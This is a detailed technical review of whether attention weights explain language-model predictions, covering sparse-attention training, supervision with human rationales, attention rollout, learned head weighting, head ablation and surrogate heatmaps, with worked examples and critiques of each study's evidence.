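Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this to two trained language models, GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. They multiplied each softmax weight by a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The gate from position j to position i is open with probability σ(q_i·k_j), where q_i is a query and k_j a key. They then continued training to solve

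minimise Σ σ(q_i·k_j), subject to prediction loss ≤ c

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and c is a limit slightly above the original model's loss (3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo). GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, which is fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens, and OLMo kept 0.44%.

To find which parts of each model mattered, Draye and colleagues replaced the internal values of heads and connections and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. In a task of copying a string of letters, 61 heads accounted for 90% of this preference in the ordinary GPT-2, compared with nine in the sparse one. Across their tasks, the ordinary models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections as the sparse models.

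This is stronger evidence for sparsity than a tidy heatmap, because it comes from interventions on the model. A reader can also trace the few remaining connections back through the layers, which is impractical when every token attends to every other. But the result concerns the retrained model, which may compute its answers differently from the original. Draye and colleagues also warn that a small number of connections does not fully explain a prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune an already trained model as the method's main drawback.

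Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, restricts attention mainly in the last layers instead. The method divides a text into phrases, placing boundaries where neighbouring tokens have dissimilar vectors, and penalises attention between phrases:

λ(ℓ) Σ A_ij · d(i, j), with λ(ℓ) = (ℓ/11)^β

Here A_ij is the attention from token i to token j, d(i, j) is the distance between their phrases, and ℓ numbers GPT-2's layers from 0 to 11. With β = 5, the penalty is 0.02 in layer 5 and 1 in layer 11. Diederich fine-tuned GPT-2 on a single book and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 7.57 to 7.87 with this penalty, and to 9.27 with a penalty of equal strength in every layer.

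The loss in performance is small largely because the attention hardly changed. A score for how closely attention keeps to the phrases rose from 0.119 to 0.194, compared with 0.509 under the equal penalty. Diederich calls this score "fidelity", but it does not measure faithfulness. In the worked example, attention kept to the phrases less in the last layer, where the penalty was strongest (0.31), than in the first, which had no penalty (0.62). The final token gave 58% of its attention to the opening phrase, "The neural network", and Diederich concludes that the model based its decision mainly on the subject of the sentence. However, an attention sink on the first token would produce the same pattern. Even if attention in the last layers were perfectly local, it would apply to vectors in which the earlier, unrestricted layers had already mixed information from different tokens. Diederich did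 not test the heatmaps by removing words, and acknowledges that people still need to evaluate them.

### Teaching attention from human highlights

Sparsity determines how many positions get weight, and human highlights can also determine which ones. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compared three penalties on the attention of BiLSTM classifiers. It used three datasets in which annotators marked the words that justify each label: e-SNLI (about 549,000 training pairs of sentences), HateXPlain (about 15,000 training posts from social networks) and Yelp-Hat (about 3,500 restaurant reviews).

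- Regularisation uses the entropy penalty and no highlights.
- Supervision rewards overlap with the human highlights.
- Semi-supervision pulls attention towards a map built by a simple rule, using the KL divergence.

For supervision, they pass each attention score through a sigmoid to get a number β_t between 0 and 1, and compare it with a_t, which is 1 for highlighted words and 0 for others. The loss is one minus the Jaccard overlap:

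1 − Σ β_t a_t / (Σ β_t + Σ a_t − Σ β_t a_t)

The published formula omits the "one minus", so minimizing it as written would reward disagreement. If "dull" is the only highlighted word in "dull little film" and the sigmoids are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.9/1.3 = 0.69 and the loss is 0.31. The loss uses sigmoids because highlights are yes-or-no marks, while attention weights must sum to 1. Supervising the weights directly did not work in these models.

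The semi-supervision rule mainly keeps nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73% of the highlighted words in e-SNLI and over 53% in the other two datasets. In e-SNLI, the rule gives more weight to words that resemble those in the other sentence. In the other datasets, it weights words by how often annotators highlighted them, so it still depends on human annotation.

Nguyen and colleagues measured plausibility by how well the attention weights separated highlighted words from the rest. Regularisation and supervision improved plausibility on all three datasets. Semi-supervision helped on Yelp-Hat and e-SNLI but had little effect on HateXPlain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. Semi-supervised attention also became only as plausible as the rule it was trained to copy.

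Semi-supervision barely reduced accuracy, but the entropy penalty was harmless only at low strength. On e-SNLI with λ at 0.06, the attention in one example collapsed onto "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second, and the model's overall F-score fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. Supervision also lowered the score on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the annotation instructions. The annotators tended not to highlight words that the two sentences share, and a model may need those words to tell whether one sentence follows from the other.

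Encoder depth mattered more than the choice of penalty. With three or five BiLSTM layers instead of one, classification improved but attention matched the highlights less well under every method. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that deeper encoders discard information that distinguishes one word from another. They therefore doubt that attention in deep transformers can be plausible. In early trials with models like BERT, no single layer or head produced plausible attention.

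But training can produce such a head. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised one of BERT's 144 heads. They got similar results with any head they chose in layers 6 to 11. They penalised the squared difference between the classification token's attention and the human highlights. Since the attention weights sum to 1, the loss is lowest when the highlighted words share the attention equally. The table compares their model's results on HateXplain with published results for an ordinary BERT.

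| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Supervised head |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Highlights that overlap by more than half (F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Match on individual words (F1) | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| Ranking of highlighted words above others | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Overlap with the human highlights quadrupled, but comprehensiveness fell slightly, so the model did not depend any more on the words the heatmap marked. Sufficiency improved, meaning the model was better at producing the answer from the marked words alone. This is some evidence of greater faithfulness, but not enough to support the paper's claim that the explanations are more faithful. The gain in plausibility is also less clear than the overlap suggests. The measure in the fourth row, which does not depend on a cut-off,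 got slightly worse, so much of the improvement may come from where the cut-off falls rather than from which words rank highest.

### A fact-checker trained on its evidence

*Refining Attention for Explainable and Noise-Robust Fact-Checking with Transformers* (Bussotti and Papotti, 2025) introduces ATTUN, which applies the idea to whole passages. A fact-checking model receives a claim and retrieved passages, many of them irrelevant, and decides whether the passages support or refute the claim. For every head in every layer, ATTUN computes the average attention between the claim (or the whole input) and a passage, and divides it by a similar average for the claim itself. A linear classifier uses these ratios to judge whether the passage is useful. The training loss adds the classifier's errors to those of the fact-checker, so both learn together. ATTUN only reads the attention weights, although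 the abstract describes a module that modifies them directly. The weights change because training adjusts the parameters that produce them.

Bussotti and Papotti compared ATTUN with the same classifier attached to a fact-checker they had trained separately, and with SHAP, which estimates each passage's influence by repeatedly removing passages. The table shows results for the transformer RoBERTa. Evidence F1 measures agreement with the passages marked as evidence in each dataset.

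| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ATTUN | Evidence F1, SHAP | Evidence F1, separate training | Evidence F1, ATTUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feverous | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| SciFact | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Accuracy did not fall on any dataset with any of the three transformers tested. The increases suggest that joint training changed how the fact-checker uses its passages, although each result comes from a single random seed.

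The evidence scores still measure plausibility. Bussotti and Papotti treat SHAP's low scores as a weakness of SHAP, but SHAP is meant to measure what the ordinary model relied on. If that model used irrelevant passages, a faithful explanation would differ from the marked evidence. They could have tested this by deleting the passages that ATTUN selects, or by applying SHAP to the ATTUN model to see whether its influential passages are now the marked ones. ATTUN learns from human judgements of what counts as evidence, unlike AT2, which learns from the measured effects of removing text.

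### Does the model use the highlighted words?

A penalty for disagreeing with human highlights trains attention to match them, but doesn't ensure that the classifier relies on the highlighted words. Suppose a hate-speech classifier relies on the name of an ethnic group, while annotators highlighted the insult beside it. The penalty moves attention to the insult, but the encoder can copy the group name into the hidden state there, as in the models trained to hide their use of certain words. The classifier then makes the same biased predictions with a heatmap that matches the human highlights, even though nobody intended to deceive. This is even easier in BERT, because a penalty on one head leaves 143 others free to carry the group name.

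Supervision can change what a model uses when the encoder cannot carry a word's information into other hidden states, or when doing so gains little. If each word stays in its own hidden state, moving attention away from a word removes most of its influence. Supervision might also settle which cue a model learns when several predict the label equally well, since relying on the highlighted one gives a lower total loss. The penalty that Nguyen and colleagues used reduced accuracy on e-SNLI, which suggests that it did restrict the information available to the model.

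To test for such a change, a researcher would delete the same words from the inputs of an ordinary and a supervised model, first the human-highlighted words and then, separately, an equal number of other words. Suppose, with invented figures, that either deletion lowers the predicted label's probability by 0.30 in the ordinary model, while in the supervised model deleting the highlighted words lowers it by 0.60 and deleting the others lowers it by 0.05. Supervision would then have shifted the model's reliance towards the highlighted words. If both drops were similarly larger in the supervised model, it would merely be more sensitive to missing text. The comprehensiveness scores of Eilertsen and colleagues cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because each model lost the words that its own attention had selected.

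### Do heatmaps help people judge a model?

Even a faithful heatmap might not help anyone decide when to trust a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people who had no background in machine learning. A neural network identified birds in photographs. One group saw only its predictions, while each of eight other groups also saw explanations from a different method. Participants then said which images they expected the network to get right and which they expected it to get wrong. Akula and Zhu counted trust as justified when these expectations were correct, and combined the scores for right and wrong predictions to measure reliance.

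Five of the methods produced heatmaps, and none of the five groups that saw them differed significantly from the group without explanations. Two other methods did significantly better. One describes a prediction in terms of concepts such as stripes, and the other shows what change to the image would have changed the answer. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the three methods without heatmaps between 6.1 and 7.4. When participants compared three networks of differing quality, heatmaps again gave no advantage over no explanation.

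The experiment does not support a claim as broad as the paper's title. Akula and Zhu call the five methods "attention based", but the five include LIME and gradient-based methods, and none displays the attention weights of a language model. Akula and Zhu chose images because they believed heatmaps were faithful there, so the result may not carry over to text. A highlighted word also has a meaning of its own, which a highlighted patch of feathers may lack.

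Their measure of trust is nevertheless a good one for supervised attention, because it tests whether people can predict the model's mistakes rather than whether they like its heatmaps. Supervision could make people worse at predicting mistakes. Readers can take a strange heatmap as a sign that something has gone wrong, but attention trained to fall on sensible words may look just as sensible when the prediction is wrong. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Eilertsen and colleagues tested whether their heatmaps helped people spot errors.

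## What do attention weights explain in today's large language models?

A large language model computes a new set of attention weights in every head of every layer for each token it writes. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model, has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 51,200 sets of weights while writing a 100-token answer. Huang and Chan point out that researchers have to compute and evaluate an attribution across every step of such an answer. Anyone who wants a single heatmap must select from these sets of weights or combine them.

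Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, showed Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards, and added that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it wrote the second sentence, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to words with no obvious connection to the sentence.

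A heatmap of the layer-19 head might tempt a reader to make three different claims, which need different evidence:

- The head read information from the positions of the three numbers. The weights are direct evidence for this, although the vectors there may be short or may contain information from other words.
- The head has a causal role in the answer. To test this, a researcher has to disable or alter the head and see whether the answer changes.
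- The number "21" in the report caused the model to write "21". To test this, a researcher has to remove or change the number in the report.

### Combining layers with attention rollout

The best-known way to combine the weights comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Their method, attention rollout, traces attention in the upper layers back to the input words. In each layer it averages the heads' weights into one matrix W, then allows for the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward unchanged. It gives attention and the residual connection equal shares:

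A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix. Rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer to the first, R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good". Each pair of numbers in the table gives the shares that one position takes from "not" and from "good".

| Position | W, layer 1 | A, layer 1 | W, layer 2 | A, layer 2 | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.68, 0.32 |
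| "good" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.44, 0.56 |

In layer 2, the position of "good" gives "not" a weight of only 0.2, but it had already taken in a lot of information from "not" in layer 1. Information from "not" can reach this position through "good" in the middle layer (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) or through "not" (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). Rollout adds the two paths to get 0.44.

A second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the two paths carry 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5.

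Rollout omits most of what a transformer does with the vectors it attends to. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list the missing parts: the value and output matrices, normalisation, and the feed-forward network in each layer. If the value vector for "not" had zero length in both layers, no information would leave that position, but rollout would still give "not" a score of 0.44. Rollout also ignores the output layer, so it produces the same heatmap whether we ask why the model predicted "positive" or why it did not predict "negative".

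Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the resulting change in the prediction with that word's attention score. The table gives Spearman rank correlations. The last column compares attention with gradients on film-review sentences in DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters.

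| Score | Verb task, layer 1 | Verb task, layer 3 | Verb task, layer 6 | DistilBERT, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Rollout did clearly better than raw attention from the last layer, but raw attention from the first layer did almost as well as rollout, presumably because each vector in that layer still represents a single word. In DistilBERT, no version of attention agreed with gradients closely enough to be useful.

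As layers accumulate, the rows of the rollout matrix can also become nearly identical, and rollout then gives almost the same heatmap for every position. Biccari and colleagues measure how different a matrix's rows are by the largest total variation distance between any two of them. In the "not good" example, this distance is 0.4 for layer 1 and 0.6 for layer 2, and the distance for the rollout is their product, 0.24. With more than two tokens, the product is an upper limit. They saw the rows converge with depth in transformers that estimate a person's age from blood measurements. Rollout's full ranking of the measurements also agreed only weakly with SHAP. These were not language models, but the mathematics is the same.

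In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row in the rollout matrix is always 1 followed by zeros. If the rows converge, they must converge to this first row. Suppose the second token of a two-token text always divides its attention equally between the two tokens. Under rollout, it keeps 75% of its own share in each layer. After 24 layers, the depth of OPT-1.3B, only 0.1% is left, and rollout assigns the other 99.9% to the first token, whatever that token is. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both their methods would favour early tokens in such models, and recommended first correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

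*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a generative model without that correction, counting only attention from the answer's tokens. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method, which changes the attention given to each token and measures the effect on the output. Attention flow was too slow to run on a large language model.

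### Choosing a different heatmap for each text

In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) try many ways of turning attention matrices into word scores and keep the best one. They average the heads' matrices, multiply them or pick a single one, then do the same for the layers. They convert the final matrix into word scores in one of four ways, such as taking the classification token's attention to each word. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 14 options for the heads, 14 for the layers and 4 for the scores, which gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 candidate heatmaps for each text.

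To choose between them, they replace each token in turn with an "unknown" token and record the fall in the predicted label's probability, d_i. When all the scores are positive, as attention weights are, a heatmap's quality is

RFT = (1/S) Σ_i d_i / r_i

where S is the number of tokens and r_i is the token's rank in the heatmap. Suppose replacing three tokens lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. A heatmap with the tokens in that order has an RFT of 0.122, and one with the reverse order has 0.067.

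The table compares methods for BERT, which has 110 million parameters. "One fixed choice" means using a single combination for a whole set of texts. The last three rows show how well each heatmap ranks the words that people highlighted. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Measure and dataset | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Averaged attention | One fixed choice | Choice per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
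| RFT, HateXplain | 0.180 | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| RFT, film reviews | 0.011 | 0.062 | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.242 |
| RFT, e-SNLI | 0.292 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.453 | 0.636 |
| Highlights, HateXplain | 0.296 | 0.391 | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.369 |
| Highlights, film reviews | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| Highlights, e-SNLI | 0.477 | 0.446 | 0.411 | 0.510 | 0.500 |

The RFT gains from choosing a heatmap for each text are circular, because the same score on the same text is used both to select the heatmap and to evaluate it. Averaged attention is one of the 784 candidates, so the selected heatmap can never score lower than averaged attention. LIME and Integrated Gradients get only one attempt each. Even random rankings would do well with 784 attempts. For example, the words in a five-word text can be ranked in only 120 ways, so 784 random rankings would almost certainly include the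 best one.

The selection also makes the attention weights unnecessary. To compute RFT, Mylonas and colleagues must first measure d_i for every token, and sorting the tokens by d_i already gives an explanation with the highest possible RFT.

One fixed choice is more useful because later texts then need no replacements. It improved RFT greatly on e-SNLI but very little on the other two datasets. It also matched the human highlights better than choosing separately for each text did, with an average rank of 2.4 against 3.6 among the ten methods compared on BERT. Agreement with highlights measures plausibility, so this doesn't show which heatmaps are more faithful, but it suggests that some of the extra RFT comes from fitting the test.

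### Learning which heads to rely on

AT2, the method that learns how much to rely on each head, avoids this circularity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted its coefficients on one set of texts and evaluated it on others, 400 from each dataset. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

They used two measures of faithfulness. The first is how far the log-probability of the model's original answer falls after they remove the five highest-scoring sources, which may be words or sentences. The second, the linear datamodeling score, tests the scores of all the sources. They remove many random subsets of the sources and use the sum of the remaining scores to predict how probable the original answer will be. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities. If three sentences have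 scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, the original answer should be more probable when only the first is kept than when only the other two are.

AT2's advantage over averaged attention on these measures was especially large for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging performed poorly. In the football example, averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, while AT2 highlighted words related to the field goals. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. No simple rule could replace the learned coefficients, because the large ones were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of the other two models.

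Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the reasoning model's written "thoughts" influenced its final answer, and AT2 again did about as well as methods that perform many removals for each text. In another test, they kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the models answer again. On HotpotQA, whose questions come with many irrelevant passages, this improved answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention did.

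This is the best evidence that attention weights can help identify the words that caused an output, but it applies to the learned combination. AT2 counts only attention that goes directly from the answer to a source. If the number "21" had reached the answer through a later word in the report, AT2 could attribute the answer to the wrong word. AT2 also adds up the scores of separate sources, so it cannot represent cases where either of two sentences alone would be enough for the answer.

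*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses the attention from each head to an image region to predict the effect of blocking attention to that region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads has 1,152 such features. The training examples include only correct answers, which is a drawback for explaining the model's mistakes.

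Eggen and colleagues, who combine attention with Shapley values, do not learn from removals. For BERT and an image transformer, they average their products of attention weights and gradients over heads and layers, counting negative gradients as zero, to get a matrix M. They then define a game in which the words are players. In the simplest of three versions, the value of a group of words S is

v(S) = Σ_{i∈S} M_{CLS,i}

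where CLS is the classification token. Adding word i to any group always raises its value by M_{CLS,i}, so the word's Shapley value is also M_{CLS,i}, and the game adds nothing to the weighted gradients in this version. Shapley values have attractive guarantees, such as dividing the whole payoff among the players, but here the payoff comes from M and not from the model's output. Eggen and colleagues accept that the scores are only as faithful as this substitute. Replacing negative gradients with zero also means that the scores cannot show a word counting against the prediction.

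### Does behaviour follow when attention moves?

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya investigated whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a language model carry information across a clause, and whether giving these tokens more attention would help further. They added a constant δ of up to 2 to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax.

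The rise in attention of 16% to 24% came with δ at 2, and they checked it only for tokens five places back. The effects, in percentage points, were small or inconsistent:

- GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had no significant change.
- OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.
- LLaMA-3.2-1B had no significant change.
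- LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.0 points, but with only two random seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without controlling it, and that function words matter because of what their hidden states contain. They may be right, but their experiment supports this only weakly. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", and their only formula for that term measures how attention falls with distance, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the models' predictions.

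The size of the shift is also puzzling. If function words receive a share F of a head's attention, adding 2 to their scores should multiply their weights by 7.39/(1 + 6.39F). A rise of only 16% to 24% would require an F of about 0.8, which is implausibly high for models that put much of their attention on a sink. OPT's reported starting weight, 0.0113, equals its average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included words that received no boost. If so, the real shift was larger than reported.

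A separate experiment measured behaviour by having the models read four facts about invented names and complete a sentence with the right name. With the target 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the other three in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya call this the opposite of what one would predict from attention, but attention fell more slowly with distance in OPT, the model that remembered better. A better argument for their view is that both models improved as the target moved further away, even though attention to distant tokens declined. However, the spacing between the facts also changed.

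### What a head reads and what it writes

Researchers have better evidence about the causal role of individual heads, because they can disable a head and measure how the answer changes. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, searched for small groups of heads that help a model weigh evidence. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, prompts with 200 symbols of two kinds. Changing the balance from 50 of the first kind and 150 of the second to the reverse shifted the model's preference between two answer words. Depending on the order of the symbols, the groups they found had one to 12 heads, and disabling them removed 65.5% to 91.6% of this shift. Disabling random groups from the same layers removed at most 7%.

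The selected heads also mattered for ordinary language. In a second task, the model read 16 reports such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. It answered correctly 77.2% of the time. Disabling eight heads that Li and colleagues had chosen using only symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen on the language task itself. In similar tests, accuracy fell by 8.6 points in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. These heads have a causal role, though Li and colleagues note that they may help produce "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the reports.

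In one check, they transferred either a head's attention pattern or the content it writes from one prompt to the other, and measured how much of the shift this reproduced, with 1 as a perfect match. For three of the four symbol orders, the content scored 0.85 to 0.92 and the attention pattern 0.12 to 0.35. For the fourth, the pattern scored 0.72 and the content 0.61. A head can therefore change the answer while attending to much the same positions, because the vectors at those positions differ. Its heatmap would show where it attended in both prompts but miss most of what made the answers differ.

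The amount of attention also does not show which heads matter. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied 50 linguistic phenomena in four models, using translations that depend on earlier context. They used gradients to estimate how performance would change if a head attended more to a particular relation between words, and checked the estimates in three of the models by increasing that attention. How much attention a head already gave to a relation was not necessarily related to the model's performance. They suggest that several heads have learned overlapping functions.

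Overlap between heads also makes it harder to judge a head's importance by disabling it. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Setting a head's output to zero can also put the model in a state it never encounters in normal use. Using the head's average output instead reduces this risk. Their review describes earlier work in which heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads that attended to rare words were essential despite lower average weights.

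Proving that a head has a causal role does not show which word caused the output. If disabling the layer-19 head in the football example changed the answer, that would show that the model needs the head. But the head might still have obtained "21" from a different position, or the model might have given the same answer if the report had omitted one of the words the head attended to.

### Legal predictions with highlighted sentences

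People still offer attention weights to users as explanations. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts which laws apply to the facts of a legal case. For each predicted law, it shows the sentences with the highest attention weights as those "most responsible" for the prediction.

The system turns each sentence into a vector with Sentence-BERT, an encoder with about 110 million parameters, not a large language model. Each law has its own three attention heads, which use the law's text as the query, and a classifier decides from the weighted sums whether the law applies. The encoder processes every sentence separately, so a weight on a sentence applies to that sentence alone, unlike a weight on a word in a BiLSTM or a deep transformer.

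Pawar and colleagues tested the explanations by removing the highlighted sentences and counting how often the system stopped predicting the law. They then kept only those sentences and counted how often the system still predicted the law.

| Cases | Prediction lost without the sentences | Prediction kept with only the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Indian criminal law | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 12.2% | 90.2% |

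In the European cases, the highlighted sentences were usually enough for the prediction but seldom necessary. The system would have predicted the same law without them in 88% of cases. Pawar and colleagues suspect that long case descriptions repeat themselves, so other sentences support the same conclusion. A lawyer could reasonably start with the highlighted sentences, but could not conclude that the prediction depended on them.

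The test also lacks a comparison with randomly selected sentences. The European dataset has only ten possible articles, and cases average more than 60 sentences, so many random selections might preserve the prediction too. Without that comparison, the 90.2% result does not show that attention weights select sentences better than chance.

Pawar and colleagues also asked two language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, to predict the laws and explain their answers in words. Pawar's own team rated these explanations highly, averaging 1.71 to 1.95 out of 2. The ratings measure plausibility. The team did not test whether the written reasons affected the models' answers, so the results cannot show which kind of explanation is more faithful.

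### Borrowing a heatmap from another model

Many people use closed language models, whose attention weights they cannot inspect. They can instead use an attention heatmap from an open model that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether one model can stand in for another this way, using yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ. It compared how models distribute attention and how their answers change when part of the passage is missing.

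Agreement between models about the effects of removing text fell from 0.451 when the researchers removed sentences to 0.168 when they removed single words. Agreement about attention, whether averaged or combined by rollout, hardly changed. Some of the fall may be noise, since deleting one word from a passage often has little effect. Even so, two models can attend to a passage in similar ways and still depend on different words. In one typical pair, the models agreed closely on how far a removal moved their internal vectors (r² = 0.86), but much less on how far it moved them towards "yes" or "no" (r² = 0.20).

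An attention heatmap from another model is therefore poor evidence about which words caused a closed model's answer. Users can test a word's effect directly, without access to the closed model's attention weights, by deleting or changing the word in the prompt and asking the model again.
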